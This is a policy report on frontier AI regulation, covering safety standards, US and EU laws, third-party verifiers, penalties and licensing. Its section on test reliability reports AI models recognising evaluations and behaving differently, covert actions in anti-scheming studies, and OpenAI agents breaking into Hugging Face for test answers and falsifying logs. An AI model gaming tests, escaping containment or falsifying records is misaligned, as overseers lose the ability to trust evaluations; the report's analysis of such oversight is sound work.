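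Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide AI governance into five layers. The law states a principle, for example that a system must be fair. A standard turns the principle into detailed requirements, an assessment procedure lays out how to check each one, and tools and metrics let a tester carry out the procedure. Certification then confirms that a particular system passed. Agarwal and Nene find that legislators often require an assessment without specifying the methods or benchmarks, so different assessors can judge the same system differently. This problem is severe for frontier AI, where legislators have written plenty of principles but the standards, assessment procedures and tools are underdeveloped.

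### Process, performance and design standards

A process standard requires a company to follow a procedure. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A rule could, for instance, limit the measured amount of help a model gives an untrained person in making a pathogen. A design standard requires a particular feature or control, such as one that prevents any single employee from copying a model's weights.

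A process standard guarantees little about the outcome, because a company can follow a bad procedure. Performance standards address the outcome directly, but work only if someone can measure it. Design standards are the easiest to check, since an inspector can see whether a required control is in place, but the control can remain mandatory long after attackers have learned to get around it.

The vetoed SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" was a very loose performance standard. Amodei's November proposal includes a stricter one, which would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, is closer to a design standard. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with rules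 due 90 days after enactment, Broadband Breakfast reports. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model-containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules could also be design standards.

| Law or proposal | Main type of standard | Who decides how much safety is enough |
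|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Process | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Process, plus a broad performance test for the largest developers | Commerce Department sets minimum framework rules; IVOs apply the performance test |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, plus mandatory frameworks | Federal government |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Design | Department of Homeland Security |
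| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Process, with detail in the Code of Practice | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |

### What the American laws and bills ask for

Most published safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The developer names the dangers it will test for, sets a capability threshold for each and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger protections against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

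According to Brookings, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover alignment with national and international standards, independent assessments, internal governance, cybersecurity for unreleased weights and incident response, and to be reviewed every year. The statute sets no required level for any of these, so a developer could choose a very high threshold, publish it and comply. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), arguing that the companies hold much of the expertise and that their disclosures will produce evidence for later rules. But they treat the frameworks' level of detail as something California still has to decide, and the value of the disclosures depends heavily on that decision.

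Developers can also lower their own thresholds. SB 53 lets them change a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, argues that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year, and it wants federal minimums for every covered developer's framework. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe in time, on the grounds that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. That may be true, but it is also a good argument for having someone else set the minimum, since under a rule that binds every competitor, no developer would have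 to stop alone.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require a review of them at least once a year. The requirements would have to address every subject the bill lists, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The wording does not make clear whether the Under Secretary could set the thresholds or only require each developer to have some. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which favours the second reading.

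The bill's performance test applies only to the top tier of developers. It requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the developers' IVOs must consider the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had skipped a $50 million safeguard that would have halved the risk, because the test compares only total benefits with total risk, whereas ordinary negligence law considers whether a cheap precaution was missing. The test also allows more risk for more useful models, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of disaster.

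Supporters see the breadth of the test as a strength. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Verifiers would have to submit their benchmarks and metrics for approval, and would lose their licences if new technology made those methods obsolete. In Agarwal and Nene's terms, Congress would supply the principle and private firms would write the standards and test procedures. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, but different verifiers could still hold developers to different levels of safety above that minimum.

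The SAFE AI Act would go further by holding models to standards the government sets. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls these "federal safety requirements", backed by civil penalties, and says the bill is designed to adapt as the technology changes. Jacobs' announcement does not specify a maximum level of risk for a model, so much would depend on the officials who fill in the details. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published a framework in October under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, would set the standards. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write risk-based standards for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control and agents that escape secure test environments.

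California may move first, but its proposed standards won't bind anyone until the legislature acts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for AI companies to replace the ones they write themselves. The standards would refer to national and international ones, and developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

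The companies have been more comfortable with process standards. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* urges other states to copy the elements that California, New York and Illinois share, beginning with a documented safety framework and public risk assessments.

### How a standard becomes binding in the EU

The EU has a long-established procedure for turning a broad legal duty into technical requirements. It has used it for toys, lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act applies it to high-risk AI systems:

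1. The legislature writes a general requirement into law. The AI Act, for example, says that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, to work out the details. It sent its AI request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025.
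3. A joint technical committee drafts the standards. Many of its experts work for companies. The national bodies then comment and vote.
4. The Commission checks each text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is now a harmonised standard.
5. Any company that follows the harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

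Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to prove that its method satisfies the law. This is slow and risky, so most companies follow the standard, which gives a text that engineers negotiated in a committee much of the force of law. Critics have long objected to giving private bodies so much influence, particularly for AI, where a standard on fairness or acceptable risk involves political choices that CEN and CENELEC have little experience of making.

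CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. The first of the AI drafts, on quality management, did not reach public comment until that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply in August 2026, and gave the missing standards as a main reason. Without them, companies would have had no accepted way to show that they had met their legal duties. The final amendment delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The duties were also postponed because many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities and more than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year delay.

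For frontier models, the EU AI Act allows a code of practice as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. The EU had to rework its draft Act in 2023 to deal with generative models, as CSIS recounts, and no harmonised standard for them existed when providers' duties began in August 2025. Providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance in the meantime, though it does not carry the presumption of conformity. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in under a year, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and published it in July 2025.

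The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must define tiers of risk, mainly by measurable capabilities, and explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable, with a margin for error. They must also report their reasoning to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The Code requires considerably more than SB 53 does, but the developer still proposes the level of acceptable risk. The drafters were able to finish quickly partly because they did not have to agree on a numerical limit.

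### How far can anyone trust the tests?

A performance standard for frontier AI needs a test that shows whether a model is dangerous. Testers try to measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a secure network, and what it tends to do, such as deceiving its user. Both kinds of test have serious weaknesses.

Capability tests are much more trustworthy when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that completes a realistic attack is capable of it, but a failure may only mean that testers wrote poor instructions, gave the model too little time or lacked a tool that a determined user will build later. Test quality is also uneven. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare results. Many also measured vaguely defined abilities, which makes it hard to know what a high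 score means.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester must see about three million sessions without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a model that handles a billion sessions a day could still misbehave a thousand times daily. Testers are more likely to find failures if they search for the situations most likely to cause them, but the results then no longer measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

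This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as outside them, and there is now good evidence that some models do not. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

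Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test, although the researchers could not say how much.

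By early 2026 the problem was interfering with assessments of new models. That January, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. In an extreme case in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test, and a regulator that saw only the final score would have learned very little about what had happened.

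Researchers can make some tests more reliable by building them from real user sessions, retraining a model to bring out abilities it may be hiding, or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic suppressed this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some settings. These methods require deep access to the model, and none is established enough for a regulator to write it into a standard and expect two laboratories to get the same result.

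### Should governments write standards now or wait?

The first argument for waiting to make technical standards binding is that they are still immature. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping today's technical safety standards out of the statute, because criteria that suit current models will fit later ones badly or not at all. Once a test carries legal weight, developers also have a reason to train models to pass it, which makes the test less informative. A weak standard can also do harm if a company that has met it stops looking for other dangers or uses its compliance as a defence in court. The EU's experience is a further warning about making legal duties depend on unfinished standards.

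Most of these arguments are about performance standards, and about statutes that are hard to amend. They have less force against a regulation that an agency reviews every year, or against design standards. An inspector can check whether a test system has a route to the internet, or whether an agent can edit its own activity log, without interpreting a model's behaviour. Rules on both points would have addressed the escape and the falsified logs in OpenAI's July test, but might not have prevented either, since a capable model may find a flaw that both the developer and the inspector missed.

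Waiting also means that developers continue to set their own thresholds and officials act without published criteria. ARI notes that the Trump administration is already preventing releases on criteria it has not specified. With even a rough standard, a developer would know what it has to fix, and a court could check the government's decision against the standard. A federal rule similar to the EU Code of Practice would also add fairly little work for the companies that signed the Code, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts among the American industry's existing commitments.

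The case is stronger for starting with security, containment, monitoring and shutdown, where inspectors can already check compliance, and using capability tests more cautiously. A standard could require stronger safeguards whenever a test finds a dangerous capability or fails to rule one out, without treating a clean result as proof of safety. Anthropic applied roughly this rule to Claude Opus 4. As tests become less conclusive, developers following the rule will have to pay for safeguards on some models that would have been harmless without them. Regulators would also need to define what counts as ruling out a capability, or developers would decide for themselves.

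## Who checks that developers comply?

A government can let developers certify their own compliance and fine those that fail to do what they certified, license private firms to check them, or send its own evaluators into the companies. California relies mainly on self-certification. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers for the largest developers, and the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo listed third-party auditing among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. The two groups disagree more about who chooses and pays the checker, and what happens after a bad report.

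### Self-certification and the Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" because companies design the precautions and public bodies verify their claims. Verification is still weak. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For now, outsiders do much of the checking by reading what the companies publish.

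One such group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

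OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, although it said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

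California's attorney general could have settled the question, but the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The episode shows how much freedom a developer has when it writes a rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework only when it released the model, when the safeguards were already either in place or missing. Publication still helped, because the Midas Project needed both the framework and the safety report to make its comparison.

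In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to reveal. They asked Congress to require independent audits. Companies promised to use auditors in that month's White House accord, but that commitment is voluntary.

### How large are the fines?

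Self-certification depends on penalties large enough that a company would rather comply than pay them. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $109 million a day, according to The Next Web. The table compares that revenue with the maximum penalties in several laws and bills. The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act come from Broadband Breakfast.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Compared with $109 million a day |
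|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 13 minutes, then 40 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.9% of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 9% |
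| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million per day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | 2%; 18% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days of revenue |

Suppose a required safety measure would delay a new model by 30 days, and the model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5%. Waiting would cost the company about $163 million in sales. If it released the model on time instead, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act for one violation over those 30 days would be $30 million. A company that cared only about money would choose the fine, even if it knew the government would catch it.

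The same $1 million would be a much larger share of a small developer's revenue. A company that barely meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer has $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $46,000 a day, so the penalty for a single violation could be 22 times its daily revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for a large company is a percentage of revenue, which at OpenAI's third-quarter rate would be about $1.2 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation would have to continue for more than three years to reach that amount. The EU rule is at least as harsh on small developers, because the maximum never falls below €15 million, roughly a full year's revenue for the company with $50 million over three years.

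Under the July text, the US attorney general could seek fines for several violations at once and could also ask a court for an injunction. A company that disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt. For a developer the size of OpenAI, an injunction is a more serious threat than a fine. But prosecutors need evidence to seek either, and a developer that certifies itself controls most of that evidence.

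### Regulatory markets

The proposal to license private checkers comes largely from Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. They proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that government agencies lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulating companies are not democratically accountable.

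Under one proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. The regulators devise their own methods and compete for clients, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of reaching that outcome. The government supervises the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the required outcome.

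Judging regulators by their results works best when failures are common enough to count. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax regulator can keep a clean record for a long time. If there is a 2% chance each year that one of its clients causes a disaster, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. For a strict regulator whose clients pose a 0.5% chance each year, the figure is 95%. A government usually couldn't tell the two apart from results alone, so it would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without.

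### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this idea to the "very large" developers, roughly five companies. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the following procedure:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes rules for licensing IVOs.
2. A firm that wants a licence submits a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will follow up on problems. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry.
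3. Each very large developer retains an IVO. The deadline is a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer reaches the top tier, whichever is later.
4. The developer gives the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
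5. At least every six months, the IVO sends an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The assessment covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.
6. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days of receiving it.

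If an IVO concludes from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

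Delivering the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over the wording before the government sees it. The 72-hour deadline runs from the IVO's own determination, so a hesitant IVO can delay it by continuing to investigate.

A larger weakness is that the $1 million daily penalty does not cover inadequate precautions, even after an unfavourable IVO report. A developer can face the penalty for failing to retain an IVO, withholding records or missing a report. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap. Otherwise, a developer that ignored its IVO's advice would mainly face bad publicity until the danger became imminent.

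The annual audit for "large" developers is a separate, narrower check. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, whereas an IVO would assess whether the framework is good enough. The auditor needs technical competence but no federal licence. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to internal records would have had to say whether OpenAI departed from its framework and explain any material departure.

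Trahan's November revision keeps the IVOs. Broadband Breakfast reports that by 29 November her office had released a section-by-section summary but not the full text. The July wording on access, deadlines and penalties may therefore change.

Anthropic's draft bill would use a lighter version of the same system. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess both the developer and its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

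### California's auditor laws

SB 813, the audit law Newsom signed in September, and AB 1405, which creates the registry of auditors, could help build a profession of AI auditors. A registry lets officials and customers see who the auditors are, but it doesn't show that they are competent. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2025 version of AB 1405 would also have let anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

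SB 813 began as a more ambitious bill. Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private verifiers, and developers they certified would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Such a defence would encourage developers to volunteer for verification, but it would also make lenient verifiers more dangerous, because they could sell protection from lawsuits along with their certificates.

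The FRONTIER Act's July text instead protects the IVO. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could bring billions of dollars in claims. But financial auditors face lawsuits from investors when they miss a fraud, and IVOs would face little of that pressure.

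All of these systems also need reliable evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the third-party audits in OpenAI's federal blueprint depend on methods that do not yet exist. This is a bigger problem for an IVO, which has to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, than for an auditor who compares a company's conduct with a written plan.

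### Does a checker go easy on the company that pays it?

The main objection to private verification is that a developer will not keep paying a firm that gives it bad news. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that AI evaluators may already have this conflict of interest when they take money from the companies they assess or sell them other services. Older industries provide much better evidence of how such conflicts affect evaluators' judgement.

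Credit rating agencies originally charged investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them once issuers paid. The increase came in bonds where S&P had more to gain from leniency, such as those likely to bring higher fees. The same business model produced far worse results before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Bad assumptions about house prices also contributed to that failure.

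Financial auditing has had similar trouble. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect them. In 2023, the board's inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits inspected, although the board picks many audits because they look risky.

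The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of several hundred factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

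AI verification would be more vulnerable than any of these markets to the loss of a single customer, because the top tier has only about five. An IVO that lost one could lose a fifth of its possible clients, or all of its income if it had no others. Dishonesty by an IVO could also be harder to expose, because two honest IVOs could disagree about the same model, whereas a second measurement easily exposes a dishonest pollution auditor.

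The July text gives IVOs a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO is therefore safest if it puts every serious doubt in writing. This incentive works only if someone other than the IVO discovers the failure.

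### Ways to protect a verifier's independence

Governments can weaken the link between a verifier's findings and its income without employing verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's July text bars large developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on pay. According to Dave and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed minimum conditions in 2025 that cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw. These rules prevent the crudest abuses, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier when its contract ends, which was also the main source of pressure in Gujarat.

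Having the regulator assign verifiers would address that directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the Under Secretary would choose which IVO assessed each of them. The July text lets developers choose their own IVO, but the bill already makes them pay registration fees to the government, so a fund would need little new administration. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, however, and Clark and Hadfield expected that competition to improve them. They could still compete for assignments, with the regulator judging the quality of their work.

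Proposals to assign outside evaluators have met strong resistance before. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. House and Senate negotiators replaced that provision with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the assignment system.

Rotating verifiers is a milder remedy. American law requires the partner leading a company's audit to change every five years, and the EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. A verifier that knows a successor will read its files has a reason to be careful. AI would need much shorter terms than ten years, since even two might cover several generations of models, but each new IVO would need months to understand a developer's systems. Rotation would also spread sensitive knowledge about models and their defences among more firms.

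Repeat checks are the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. The July text already lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If officials ordered these assessments at random and used a different IVO, every verifier would know that its work might be checked.

The bill also directs the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are. The GAO can recommend changes but cannot remove a licence. The same small group of experts moves among developers, evaluators and government, a problem that contract rules miss and the GAO's reports would help spot. Since completing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another Cal OES, and an adviser OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field, but an evaluator who hopes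 to work for a developer next year may hesitate to offend it. Banning evaluators from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would avoid the payment problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues describe. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" before systems are widely used.

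An evaluator who works inside a company every day can see things that a report every six months won't include. A resident evaluator with access to OpenAI's test logs might have asked about the irregular activity of May 2026 two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant.

Government inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they watch. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks, even though the banks had not chosen them. The nuclear regulator limits this risk by keeping resident inspectors at one site for no more than seven years.

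Staffing is probably the harder problem. AI companies pay far more than the government, and evaluators would need to understand unreleased models about as well as the people building them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, however, says it is outside testing organizations that lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He is right about clearances, because judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon can require classified knowledge that few private firms hold.

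Government evaluators also work for an administration that may be in a dispute with the developer. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and a company in that position would have reason to worry about how officials might use their access to its records. Private verifiers are somewhat more independent of such disputes, but less than they appear to be, because a political appointee would issue and revoke their licences.

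Senate negotiators have discussed a proposal that would let the commerce secretary both ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough.

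Combining government and private checks makes sense, because the government could keep its scarce specialists for classified questions and surprise checks while private verifiers did the routine work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that private checkers can be honest when the regulator assigns them, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their work. Of these safeguards, the July FRONTIER text provides only for the repeat checks, and it lets developers choose their verifiers.

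## How would a licence to release a frontier model work?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model months before its verifier reported on it. Under a licensing system, the release would be illegal until an authority approved it. US senators have proposed licences for advanced AI since 2023, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the latest proposal, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026.

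### Registration, notification and licensing

Governments use registration to learn who is working in an industry. A company supplies its name and some basic facts, then carries on as before. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would list large frontier developers and their owners in a public registry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the registrations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, a 2026 document from Rep. Trahan's office.

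Under a notification rule, a developer reports a particular event to the government and can then go ahead. Under the CLEAR Act, which Schiff and Senator John Curtis introduced in February 2026, a developer would have to tell the Register of Copyrights, before releasing a generative model to the public, which copyrighted works it had used to build the model, according to Sen. Schiff's office (2026).

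A developer that needs a licence cannot release a frontier model until the government approves it, whereas one that only has to give notice can go ahead if the agency does nothing. OpenAI's federal blueprint falls between the two. It would make CAISI evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of this requirement depends on CAISI's staffing. An understaffed agency would let models through unexamined under OpenAI's plan, whereas a licence requirement would delay them all until the agency could examine them.

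American drug law once worked much like the first of these. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey doubted the evidence for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale.

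### What would need approval?

A government could require approval for the company, the training run, internal use of the model, or its release.

| What needs approval | What the authority examines | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Safety procedures, security and staff | Careless developers working on frontier models | A competent company can still build a dangerous model |
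| The training run | Planned size, security and expected capabilities | The creation of a dangerous model | There is no finished model to test |
| Internal use | The model, finished or partly trained | Accidents during testing, and unsafe use of the model to build its successor | Developers use many versions, and it is hard to say when "use" begins |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers and the public | Harm may already have happened inside the company |

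A regulator that decides later has better evidence but can prevent less harm. Before a training run, it has to rely on predictions, and predictions of what larger models could do have often been wrong. By the time of release, testers can examine the model itself, but the company may already have been using it to write code for months.

Recent proposals place the decision at different stages. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. Amodei's November outline starts earlier, requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Common Dreams reports that it also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

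Senator Sanders's bill could work like a licence or a pause, depending on how quickly regulators act. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies developing advanced AI to suspend that work until regulators set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A three-month suspension would resemble licensing with a delayed start, while a five-year one would effectively be a pause. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

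### From Altman's testimony to the MONITOR Act

Licensing became prominent in Washington on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not slow down smaller companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. IBM's Christina Montgomery argued instead for regulating particular uses of AI.

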